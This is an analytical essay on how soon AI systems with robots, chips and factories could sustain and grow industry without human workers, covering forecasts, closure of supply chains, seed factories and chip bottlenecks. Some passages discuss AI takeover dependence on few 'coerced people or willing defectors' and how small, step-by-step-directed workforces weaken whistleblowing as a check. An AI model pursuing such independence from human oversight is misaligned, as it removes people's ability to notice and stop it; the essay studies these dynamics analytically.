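People disagree sharply about how long human workers will be needed. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for the end of that need. It would be reached when a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots, mines and power plants that support them, could go on making more of itself if every person suddenly died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. She calls the point at which machines first produce anything on their own "adequacy".

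Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years below 10%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, he gives a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Part of the difference between their forecasts comes from Cotra's view that very capable AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines and skip humanoid robots. The rest comes from disagreement about whether intelligence or hardware is holding robots back.

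Cotra thinks today's robots are limited mostly by their AI. If so, better AI could put the existing bodies to work at once, and production would only have to keep growing. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready. He doubts that today's hands match human ones, and he is more worried about the cost of repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out is not worth buying. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, and expected them to be everywhere soon. They worked, but they are still not everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots.

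In Binder's model, an automated economy still doubles in 1.5 years when robots and computing both cost ten times as much. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would slow growth no more than robots that cost ten times as much. But a robot that lasted a week instead of two years would wear out a hundred times as fast, far outside the range that test covers. The model also assumes that other robots do the repairs.

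Lee next objects that the remaining human tasks are scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and fix whatever goes wrong at a particular mine in Chile. Even if robots do 99% of each job, somebody must be there for the other 1%. He expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised machines with people, because a machine bolted to the floor can do most of a job if someone sets a box of parts beside it. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would take on many of these tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code from the same broad training.

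They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover much of it by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. The profit argument is strongest for the chip factories themselves. It is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, and there Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that learn quickly.

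The factory trials fit Lee's doubts about robot bodies, scattered tasks and know-how better than they fit Cotra's timetable, though Figure's jump from 9% to 56% came from training alone, as Cotra would expect. Cotra's milestone is also stricter than an industrial loop requires, because an industry can grow very fast while still employing people, provided it can find enough of them.

### People directed by AI

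AI could get more out of human workers before robots are ready by directing them step by step, as Shulman proposed. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people.

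Forethought estimates that AI-directed labour would raise physical output very roughly tenfold. A gain that large has to come from several smaller ones multiplied together. Office staff whose work AI has taken over can move to manual jobs. Each worker spends less time working out what to do and more time doing it. Coaching brings the average worker closer to the best. If, for illustration, these changes multiplied the number of manual workers by 3, their hands-on time by 2 and their skill by 1.7, output would rise about tenfold.

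The skill factor depends on how much better the best workers are than average. David Manheim objected that Forethought had assumed a normal distribution, in which nobody is many times better than average. If a few workers are many times better, copying them would bring a much larger gain. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually do find a normal distribution, even when they measure output objectively. If the standard deviation is 30% of the average, the best worker in a hundred produces about 1.7 times the average.

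AI direction helps least with tasks that depend most on tacit knowledge. A novice can learn from an AI over an earpiece which bolt to turn, but the AI also needs data on how the joint should feel when the bolt is tight enough, and perhaps nobody has recorded that.

A single firm also benefits less from the method than a country does. A country can move its existing office staff into workshops, but a firm has to recruit people. In the example above, the firm keeps only the gains in hands-on time and skill, which let each person it hires do the work of about 3.4 ordinary workers.

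### The one task in twenty

Binder's twentyfold headroom relies on displaced workers moving into the tasks that people must still do. If those tasks are a share h of all work, the headroom is a factor of 1/h. A share of one in twenty allows 4.3 doublings, and one in a hundred allows 6.6, only 2.3 more. If AI direction let each person do 3.4 times as much of the remaining work, the twentyfold limit would become 68-fold, or about six doublings.

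A private industry that is highly automated from the start has no displaced workers to draw on, so its staff must grow as fast as its output unless the human share of the work falls. If it does the work of 100,000 people and leaves one task in twenty to humans, it needs 5,000 employees. After output doubles five times, it does the work of 3.2 million people and needs 160,000 employees. To stay at 5,000, it would have to halve the human share at every doubling, down to one task in 640.

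The remaining workers would also be in a strong bargaining position. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* shows that automating some steps of a task raises demand for people in the remaining steps, and that this demand falls only when machines can do the whole task. Until then, an almost fully automated private industry would depend heavily on a few people. Some would have knowledge that the industry couldn't quickly replace, and they could ask for more money or leave.

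Workers could also refuse or report what they saw. If each of 5,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to the authorities in a given year, and decided independently, the chance that nobody did would be under 1%. With 500 employees, the number planned for RoboFab, it would be about 60%. A small group with a workshop could reduce the risk by involving few people, but its operation would also stay small. A very rich firm could hire thousands of people openly, since making robots is legal, and its employees would have something to report only if they learned of an illegal purpose. People who follow instructions one step at a time might never learn of it, so AI-directed workers are a weaker check on their employer than skilled staff who understand the whole project.

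Cotra therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people, 10,000 or 1,000. She guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions. Once the number falls to the thousands or hundreds, she writes, a small number of "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. She is writing about AI takeover, but the same number matters for a human group that wants to grow an industry without public consent. A faction inside a government starts with soldiers and officials it can give orders to, though any of them can disobey.

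## Material closure and the smallest workable seed

An industry that needed no workers would still need parts, materials and energy. The fewer of these it made itself, the more it would depend on outsiders. Full closure is a demanding standard because, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a self-replicating factory has to make every component of itself and every tool that makes those components.

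A machine's ability to copy itself means little unless we know what its surroundings supply. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the NASA study's final report, describes a row of industrial robots that are complete except for one fuse each. The first working robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then starts working. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but whoever built the row did almost all the work. Real factories fall somewhere between this case and the opposite extreme, a machine with complete closure, which could build its copy from a cloud of loose atoms.

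### Five ways to measure closure

- Closure by mass is the share of the weight of new equipment that the industry makes itself.
- Closure by count is the share of the number of parts.
- Closure by value is the share of the cost.
- Closure by energy is the share of the industry's energy that its own power plants supply.
- Closure by information is the share of the designs, software and control that comes from inside the industry.

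The first three differ because some of the hardest parts to make are very light. Freitas and Merkle report that early studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure at 90 to 96%. The remainder was items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96% closure by mass, a solar-cell factory on the Moon would need a twenty-fifth as much cargo from Earth. But a machine that makes microchips weighs several tons and its product a few ounces, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1, so reaching full closure would take a great deal of extra equipment.

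Closure by count depends on what counts as a part. Stevens designed a simulated machine that builds a copy of itself from a disorganised collection of parts. Of its 59,504 parts, 49,152 are memory. If the machine received its memory ready-made, its closure by count would fall to 17%, though a real memory chip fits billions of cells on a small piece of silicon.

The time a machine takes to produce its own mass can also give a false impression of how fast industry can grow. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, notes that most industrial machines produce their own mass in a few days. Industry as a whole takes far longer to double because machines generally don't make copies of themselves. A pipe mill, for example, makes pipes.

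Closure by value is the most useful measure for working out an industry's purchases, but it doesn't show whether anyone will sell the parts or whether the industry could replace them if the seller stopped.

An industry can make all its parts and still lack energy closure if it buys its electricity from the grid. Freitas estimated that the information needed to describe the lunar factory would take up 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes. That once looked like a large burden but now fits on a phone. Controlling the factory is harder. If its robots run on an AI model that another company hosts, that company can stop them, even if the factory makes all its own parts.

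### Closure engineering

Closure engineering means redesigning products and processes until an industry can make its own inputs. In the NASA team's procedure, designers list everything in the factory and ask whether the factory can make each part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. They fill each gap with another machine, but that machine's own parts may create new gaps. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, since every correction changes the count.

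According to Freitas, the procedure ends only if making each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind. If the factory starts with N kinds of part and each requires an average of r new ones, the final number is N + Nr + Nr² + …, which equals N/(1 − r) when r is below 1. A design with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if r is 0.5 and with 10,000 if r is 0.9.

Designers can lower r by using the same few parts and processes everywhere. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, a NASA appendix on the lunar factory's workshops, estimates that perhaps 300 fabrication techniques are in widespread use and chooses four: plaster casting, extrusion, laser machining, and depositing metal vapour to make thin sheets. It assumes that a typical part weighs 0.1 kg, so a 100-tonne factory has about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. To copy all million parts in a year, the casting robot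 would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds.

The team didn't show that four processes are enough. They wrote that checking every part would probably take tens of thousands of working hours, even for the simplest system. They argued instead that the four processes could make the common parts of ordinary machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, which would make up most of the factory. The argument is reasonable for a bracket or a pipe but weaker for a ball bearing. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, and a bearing needs a much finer finish, which the laser would have to provide. Chips would need a separate unit, which the team estimated at 7 tonnes, or 7% of the whole factory.

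Choosing common materials helps too. Freitas calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of new equipment. For a chemical element n, the amount is

Rₙ = Oₙ/(Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the equipment, Iₙ is its share of the soil and Eₙ is the fraction that the refinery recovers. The element with the largest Rₙ sets the total. Equipment with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000 kg of soil per kilogram, while a factory redesigned to use 18 elements would need 45 kg. In either case, between 2 and 14 kg is enough for 90% closure, so the last tenth costs far more than the first nine. Freitas concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%.

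Miners on Earth start from concentrated ores, so these ratios don't carry over. Using fewer elements would still help a loop on Earth, because it would need fewer kinds of mines and refineries.

### Seeds on paper and machines that exist

The NASA team chose a 100-tonne seed and a one-year replication time for its lunar factory as trial values. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly 100 tonnes. The materials analysis reached 100% closure on paper, but the parts analysis showed only that closure was plausible. Freitas calculated that the factory could reach an output of a million tonnes a year after ten years if every new machine helped with the next copy as soon as it was finished. Freitas and Merkle report that a working group at a 1979 NASA workshop had already estimated that 100 tonnes of equipment would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells by ordinary production,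 but less than 20 if it copied itself first.

The team proposed developing the factory in three stages. Robot arms would first assemble copies of themselves from ready-made circuit cards and joints. They would then do the same from individual chips, motors and bearings, and finally build the machines that make those parts. NASA did not fund the plan.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) also begins with a seed that cannot copy itself. The first shipment to the Moon weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth operate it remotely at first. The seed builds cruder equipment from poor alloys, about 2.5 times as heavy as the original, and later generations improve on that. The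 share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth.

The slower version of this plan lands 12 tonnes on the Moon in total and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The faster version lands 41 tonnes and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Electronics make up only about 390 kg, or 5%, of the first shipment. If the lunar factories never made their own electronics and the share stayed at 5%, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would contain about 2,000 tonnes of imported electronics, about fifty times the faster version's total cargo.

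The results come from a spreadsheet and depend heavily on a few inputs. The printers in the main case make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg, and at that speed a generation could take ten years to build the next one. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts instead. Lowering the share of time with solar power from 70% to 40% cut growth more than tenfold. The study also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the remote operators.

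Shubov proposes a "guided" factory without full closure, which makes simple machines and imports the most complicated ones from Earth. A human crew runs it on site or remotely from Earth, and the crew grows with the factory. An early loop on Earth would work more like this than like the fully automatic designs, but Shubov estimates that designing even the part that shapes metal and assembles machines could take hundreds of thousands of years of expert work.

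*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) avoids repeated imports by sending them all on one rocket, which carries a base station, four robots and several thousand circuit-board modules. The robots make everything else with roughly nineteenth-century methods. In the simulation, they become 3,000 robots in 12 years. Each new robot needs modules from the original supply, so the robots can multiply quickly only until the modules run out.

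None of the designs in this table has been built.

| Design | Starting equipment | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | Copies itself in 1 year |
| Interstellar probe by Freitas | 443 tonnes | Copies itself in about 54 years |
| "Auxons" by Lackner and Wendt | About 20 kg each | Copies itself in about 140 days |
| Lunar industry by Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, then further shipments | 156 to 40,000 tonnes in about 20 years |
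| Asteroid robots by Jensen | Four robots, a base station and circuit boards | 3,000 robots in 12 years |

Existing machines are much more modest. RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, produced a desktop 3D printer that prints roughly half of its own parts by count, excluding nuts and bolts. Its owner buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assembles the printer by hand. Its closure by value is lower because the printed plastic parts are among the cheapest.

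Around 2000, according to Freitas and Merkle, University of New Mexico graduate student Matt Moses cast Lego-like plastic blocks for a machine meant to assemble a copy of itself from such blocks. A Lego robot by Suthakorn and Chirikjian has copied itself in the laboratory. It is very quick for its size because it only joins a few complex parts that people have made. These experiments show that machines can assemble copies of themselves, which is the first of NASA's three stages. They provide almost no evidence about the third, in which the machines also make the parts.

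Nobody knows how small a fully closed seed could be. The world's factories together have full closure, since people built them with other factories, so at least one closed set exists. Freitas wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and no later design settles it. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) defines a seed as a subset of machines that can make the whole set, and gives an exact method for finding the cheapest one. The method is to list every subset, draw an arrow from each one to whatever it can build, and pick the cheapest subset from which the arrows lead to the full set. With only 100 kinds of machine there are about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to check. The method also requires knowing what each subset can build, which is the difficult part for real factories.

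### What the last five percent costs

A seed worth $1 billion would need about 12.4 doublings to match the $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in American manufacturing. If closure is 95% by value, the industry would have to buy 5% of everything it adds from outside the industry. That comes to about $270 billion of parts, half of it during the last doubling.

| Closure by value | Imported parts over the whole buildup | In the last doubling |
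|---|---|---|
| 90% | $540 billion | $270 billion |
| 95% | $270 billion | $135 billion |
| 99% | $54 billion | $27 billion |
| 99.9% | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion |

These figures leave out replacements. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year and the industry doubles yearly, replacements at 95% closure add nearly $40 billion. To keep its yearly imports constant, the industry would have to halve the imported share at every doubling, from 5% to about a thousandth of 1%.

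Paying for the missing parts is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a growing industry also has more to sell. If outsiders charge no more for the parts than it would cost the industry to make them, buying them doesn't slow growth. If the parts are 5% of the cost of new equipment at that price and outsiders charge five times as much, equipment that would have cost $1 costs $0.95 + $0.25 = $1.20, and growth falls by a sixth. At twenty times as much, growth falls by about half. A refusal to sell is far worse, since growth stops once the stock of parts runs out.

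The total supply of imported parts may also be too small. A loop that doubled every year would need $135 billion of them in its last year, nearly twice the yearly revenue that Shulman gave for TSMC. Planetary reducers, which are used in robot joints, would run short much earlier. On Epoch AI's figures, a loop that bought its reducers could make at most about 500,000 humanoids a year until the reducer makers expanded.

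### Minimum efficient scale

A plant's minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which its cost per unit comes close to the lowest achievable. A machine shop can work well with a few machines, but an oil refinery, a steelworks with blast furnaces or a modern chip plant has to be very large, because much of the equipment costs nearly as much in a small plant as in a big one.

Binder's growth rates don't include this problem, because he assumes that each industry needs the same equipment per unit of output at any size. This is reasonable for the American economy, which has many full-sized plants in most industries. But a $1 billion seed spread across all 398 of his industries would have an average of about $2.5 million for each, which would not buy a chip plant.

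The lunar factory had the same difficulty. Freitas reports that the chemical plant for extracting elements from soil had a minimum workable mass of about 1 tonne. The design used two 1.25-tonne plants, so a much smaller seed would have needed a different process. The team scaled down other equipment. The appendix on parts starts with a design for a fibreglass plant that weighs 111 tonnes and makes 9,100 tonnes a year, and assumes that mass shrinks in proportion to output. This implies a plant of about 120 kg for the 10 tonnes that the factory might need.

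Engineers have a rule of thumb that the cost of a process plant rises with about the 0.6 power of its capacity. A plant with a thousandth of the capacity would cost about a sixty-third as much, or 16 times as much per tonne of output. To see how much this matters, suppose that in the invented two-industry economy that grew at 0.7 a year, the machine industry works equally well at any size but the materials plants follow the rule.

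| Size of materials plant, compared with an efficient one | Machines needed per tonne a year | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| A tenth | 3.8 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| A hundredth | 9.5 | 0.09 | 7.6 years |
| A thousandth | 23.8 | −0.02 | Never; the loop shrinks |

At a thousandth of full size, the machines wear out faster than the loop can replace them. The rule is crude over so wide a range of sizes, and designers could choose processes that suit small plants, such as melting scrap in an electric furnace instead of smelting ore in a blast furnace. The penalty for small size also falls as the loop grows, but because a small closed seed grows slowest at the start, working back from a large economy's growth rate underestimates how long the early growth takes.

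A seed could avoid the penalty by including one full-sized plant of each kind, but it would then have to be large. For illustration, if an efficient chip plant costs $5 billion and chip-making accounts for 1% of a balanced loop's equipment, the whole loop needs $500 billion of equipment to keep the plant busy. The industry with the highest ratio of plant cost to equipment share sets the minimum size. A redesign that used simpler chips or fewer materials would lower that minimum, and molecular manufacturing, if it worked, might allow far smaller seeds.

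### Trading for what is missing

A seed on Earth can make what it makes well, sell some of that output and buy whatever else it needs, so it doesn't have to be closed. In the two-industry example, suppose a loop builds only machines and buys its materials from suppliers at half a machine per tonne. Each machine uses 0.4 tonnes, so the loop sells a fifth of its machines to pay for materials. It takes half a machine working for a year to build a new one, so growth is 0.8/0.5 − 0.1 = 1.5 a year. That is twice as fast as the full loop, because the suppliers own the equipment-heavy part of the process and accept an ordinary return on it. If the price rose to 1.5 machines per tonne, the loop would grow at 0.7 a year, no faster than if it made its own materials.

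A seed that trades can also earn money from its first year, which weakens an older objection to large replicators. Freitas and Merkle argued that they make little commercial sense, because investors would pay skilled operators for 2 to 20 years while the machines multiplied, and end up with a factory that might be nearly obsolete. That assumes the machines produce nothing for sale in the meantime. AI might also replace most of the operators.

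The advantage lasts while the loop is small compared with its suppliers. At an exponential growth rate of 1.5 a year, it would grow a thousandfold in under five years, and by then its suppliers would have to build new mines and mills for it. After that, it could grow only as fast as they did, unless it built its own mines and mills.

A group with only a workshop can't afford an efficient plant in any heavy industry, so it has to trade. A very rich firm can own full-sized plants and sell the output it doesn't need. Ford owned much of its supply chain at its River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918. Freitas and Merkle describe how the complex received ore, limestone and coal from Ford's own mines and quarries and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. It achieved nearly full closure for cars, which is easier than closure for the presses, furnaces and machine tools that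 make cars.

Any group that trades is visible to its suppliers. A supplier has to know what to make and where to deliver it, and it would notice if it had to double its output every year for one customer. Higher closure reduces this dependence, but the group first has to buy the large, specialised equipment for it.

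## Robots built from simple parts and older chips

An industry that can't make a part can buy it or design a robot that works without it. The designers of today's humanoids wanted light, quick, accurate machines and could order whatever parts they liked. A closed-loop industry could use heavier, clumsier robots if its own workshops could make more of the parts. This could work under Binder's model, in which robots that cost several times as much would slow growth only moderately.

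### Substitutes for the hard parts

| Part | Simpler substitute | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | Hydraulic joints, or larger motors with fewer gears | Wasted energy and leaks, or heavier arms |
| Rare-earth magnets | Induction motors, or ferrite magnets | More weight and more heat |
| Copper windings | Aluminium windings | Motors about 1.3 times larger |
| Optical encoders | Capacitive encoders, as in digital calipers | Less accuracy, more trouble from moisture |
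| Many-jointed hands | Two-finger grippers, or tools bolted to the arm | Frequent tool changes, some jobs out of reach |
| Legs | Wheels | Flat floors only |
| Nickel-based batteries | Iron-based batteries, or a power cable | Up to about half as much weight again, or a short range |

Reducers matter most, since suppliers make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A comment on Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), a proposal for a small metalworking shop that copies itself, suggests hydraulic joints instead. A single large pump supplies pressurised oil to every joint, and a valve at each joint controls the movement. The joints then need no gears, no large motors and far fewer power electronics. Pressurised oil can also replace hardened ball bearings in supporting the rotating shafts of machine tools. However, each valve has sliding parts that must fit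 to within a few micrometres, so the robot still needs precise parts. Boston Dynamics built hydraulic versions of its Atlas humanoid for about a decade before it switched to electric joints in 2024.

Magnets are easier to avoid. The strongest ones contain neodymium, and those for hot motors also contain 2 to 4% dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets use common materials but store about a tenth as much energy. An induction motor needs no permanent magnets because its coils create a current in the rotor, though that current wastes some energy as heat. Binder estimates that motors wound with aluminium instead of copper are about 1.3 times larger and heavier. The weight difference may be smaller, since an aluminium conductor weighs half as much as a copper one carrying the same current.

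Both kinds of motor need a core of thin, insulated steel plates. Factories stamp these out in bulk, and another commenter told Feynman that cutting each one on a milling machine would take far too long. Feynman agreed and pointed to the small rolling machine in his design, which would make the thin sheet but wouldn't speed up the cutting.

The other substitutes reduce performance less. Binder notes that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A camera can also make up for a loose joint, because the robot detects the error and corrects it. This works for loading a machine, but not for grinding a bearing, where the grinding machine itself has to be accurate.

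Few people have tried to work out such designs as a whole. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* identifies only one public example of engineering that starts from explicit assumptions about AI labour, Binder's minimal solar power system. The table lists the penalty for each part separately, but the penalties compound, because a heavier motor in the wrist needs stronger joints at the elbow and shoulder.

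### Chips that move a robot and chips that think for it

A robot's control chips read its sensors and set how much current power transistors send to each motor. These control chips can be mature-node chips, made with older processes and larger features. The Motorola 68000, a processor from 1979, had about 68,000 transistors with features of 3.5 micrometres, and a chip of that class could run a few joints. Power transistors don't need small features.

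The chips that compute what the robot should do are much harder to replace, but they don't have to be in the robot. In both Feynman's design and Binder's model, they are in a data centre. Binder assumes that one petaFLOP/s, a million billion calculations a second, can match a human brain. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 petaFLOP/s. A robot that works around the clock needs the full petaFLOP/s and replaces about four workers. Binder's $425,000 server supplies 30 petaFLOP/s with eight processors.

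| Robots | Computing power (petaFLOP/s) | Servers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, each replacing one worker | 2,300 | 77 | $33 million |
| 10,000, working around the clock | 10,000 | 330 | $140 million |
| 1 million, each replacing one worker | 230,000 | 7,700 | $3.3 billion |
| 1 million, working around the clock | 1 million | 33,000 | $14 billion |

At the central estimate, computing for a robot that never stops costs about $14,000, or about half the price of a $30,000 body. But Carlsmith's range runs from a hundredth of the central figure to a hundred times it, so the servers could cost anywhere from a negligible $140 per robot to $1.4 million, or from $140 million to $1.4 trillion for a million robots. Comparisons with the brain can't narrow the range much, since nobody knows how efficiently a future AI will run a robot.

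Older chips could probably do the same work. Google's first AI chip, which went into its data centres in 2015, used a 28-nanometre process that several manufacturers can now run. It could do up to 92 trillion simple calculations a second, so a robot working around the clock would need 11 of them, and a million robots would need 11 million. If each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, yields about 150 working chips, those 11 million would take about 73,000 wafers. TSMC planned its first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes chips of about this generation, to produce 55,000 wafers a month. At that rate, it could supply the chips in about six weeks. They would draw roughly 800 megawatts, twice as much as Binder's servers.

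Real performance would be worse, because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. On some of Google's language-processing networks, the chip reached only about 4% of its peak speed. If the robots' AI did as badly, a million robots would need at least 10 gigawatts of power and about 270 million chips, which would take the factory nearly three years to make. The memory chips would have to come from other factories. A newer chip design made with the same process could probably do much better than 4%, because engineers have since learned how to build chips for large AI models.

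Better software would also make old chips more useful. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years. The hardware gains depend partly on newer factories, but the software gains apply to chips of any age. After five yearly doublings in software efficiency, a given task would need 1/32 as much computation.

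### What an older chip factory needs

A chip factory, or fab, that uses older processes doesn't need extreme-ultraviolet machines, the industry's best-known bottleneck. These machines print the smallest features and cost about $300 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States. A 28-nanometre fab can use older machines that print with ultraviolet lasers, but few firms make those either.

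The fab also needs silicon with less than about one impurity atom in a billion, and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that records each printed pattern. Other supplies include dozens of pure gases and acids and large amounts of purified water and filtered air. The fab needs technicians and spare parts for hundreds of machines, because one machine that drifts out of adjustment can spoil weeks of work. The Kumamoto fab's announced cost was about $8.6 billion, and production began in late 2024, more than two and a half years after construction started.

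Larger chip features make some of this easier, because factories can print features of about 350 nanometres or more with mercury lamps, without lasers or the neon gas inside them. But a commenter on Feynman's proposal says that even 1980s chips need a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure materials, so the machines would have to build a complex chemical industry first.

People have made chips on a much smaller scale. Sam Zeloof made one with six transistors in his family's garage in 2018, when he was still at school, and one with about 100 transistors in 2021. The second had 10-micrometre features, the same size as those in Intel's first processor, from 1971. In Japan, the Minimal Fab project developed a line of cabinet-sized machines that make features of about a micrometre on half-inch wafers without a clean room.

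Judging by feature size alone, a line like the Japanese one could make a robot's control chips. It couldn't make useful AI chips, because a circuit with one-micrometre features takes up roughly a thousand times the area of the same circuit at 28 nanometres. Both projects bought their silicon and chemicals from ordinary suppliers, so they show that a very small group can process wafers but not that it can supply its own.

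### Would chips hold back the buildup?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine the materials for chip factories, then build and run them. The new chips train better AI, which designs better robots. People who know the industry well tend to doubt that this loop could run quickly.

The Samsung engineer considers a scenario in which AI does all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots also arrive. In that case, he expects chip output to grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years instead of 7%, and output of the most advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2% instead of 14%. Even at the fastest of these rates, output would take about four years to double. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and engineers need one or two years of trial production before a new advanced process works reliably. Concrete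 takes about a month to reach full strength. He thinks robots would add little because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair.

The engineer calls the 20 to 30% speed-up a guess. Most of these delays affect when the first new fab opens, not how many open together, because a month of curing delays fifty fabs no longer than it delays one. The number of fabs depends on how fast toolmakers can expand, and the engineer says he would change his mind if ASML passed 200 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year within two years. His forecast is more convincing for the first few years than for a mature automated industry.

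dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, expects even a superintelligent AI to depend on human chipmakers for 10 to 20 years. He relies mainly on the industry's unwritten knowledge. Samsung and TSMC buy the same machines and have comparable research budgets, yet TSMC gets a much larger share of working chips from each wafer. If years of effort by a rich, expert company haven't closed that gap, money alone would not quickly produce a new leading-edge chipmaker. The argument is weaker for older processes, which more companies have mastered.

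Replying to a reader, Binder said that semiconductors are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. He argued that if fabs take longer to build, the economy can start more of them. His model of the shift from today's economy also left him sceptical of a chip bottleneck, but he said he could be missing one because the model counts chips within a larger sector. Chips might also become the constraint only at the third or fourth doubling, after a fast start.

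The history of the chip industry gives the doubters some support. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the industry has used its own improved hardware for decades. It has grown faster than the world economy, but never explosively. However, it has also needed more skilled people as it grew, and full automation would remove that need.

Stockpiling processors could postpone the problem. At Binder's central estimate of the computing each robot needs, a firm with 100,000 processors of the kind in his servers could run about 375,000 robots around the clock. If it started with 10,000 robots, it could double their number five times before it needed another processor. If better software halved the computing per robot every year while the number of robots doubled, the stock would last until the software stopped improving or the processors wore out. If each robot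 needed a hundred times the central estimate, the same processors could run fewer than 4,000 robots, too few for the initial 10,000.

Control chips are easier to store because they are light and cheap. If they cost 1% of the price of a $30,000 robot, enough for a million robots would cost $300 million. A rich AI company already owns the processors, although using them for robots would mean giving up what they could earn elsewhere. A group with a workshop would have to rent computing.

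### Feynman's metal shed

Carl Feynman, who has worked on robots and supercomputers, proposes a machine called an Autofac that makes almost everything from steel and imports the rest. It is a shed that measures one metre on each side and weighs about 50 kg. It holds a 30-centimetre robot with two arms, a small lathe and milling machine, a grinder, an oven and tools for winding motors and drawing wire. The owner feeds in 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts. The shed first builds an empty shed next to itself, then fills it with copies of its own machines.

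Feynman estimates the copying time from four numbers. A human machinist would take about a year to build a machine shop, a figure he derived from machine prices and checked with one professional. Machines a fifth of normal size finish their work five times as fast, because their tools move at the same speed over a fifth of the distance. The robot works four times as many hours as a person but takes twice as long over each job. So the copying time is

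1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

Forethought agrees that smaller things are quicker to build and gives bacteria as an example. Small organisms have more surface for their weight, so they can take in material faster. The rule doesn't hold for all equipment, though. Feynman says that small electric motors have to be larger in proportion, and ovens also scale down badly. He guesses that a steel furnace needs to hold at least a cubic metre of metal to stay hot.

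At this rate one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three. Feynman suggests putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they would build their own wind turbines and steel mills. Outsiders would supply a "starter pack" for each new Autofac, containing electronics, copper wire, abrasives and other non-steel parts. He puts the pack at about a kilogram, but he also says 6% of the inputs are lubricant, which would add 3.6 kg. At 3 kilowatts each, a billion Autofacs would need nearly as much electricity as the world generates now.

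The five-week figure is fairly robust as an estimate of metalworking time. If the robot took ten times as long as a person on each job, instead of twice as long, copying would still take only six months. The larger error, as several commenters pointed out, is that the estimate covers only metalworking, while outsiders supply the parts of industry that are slow to expand. One argued that the starter pack should be measured by the effort needed to make it rather than by its weight, and that most of the difficulty is in making it.

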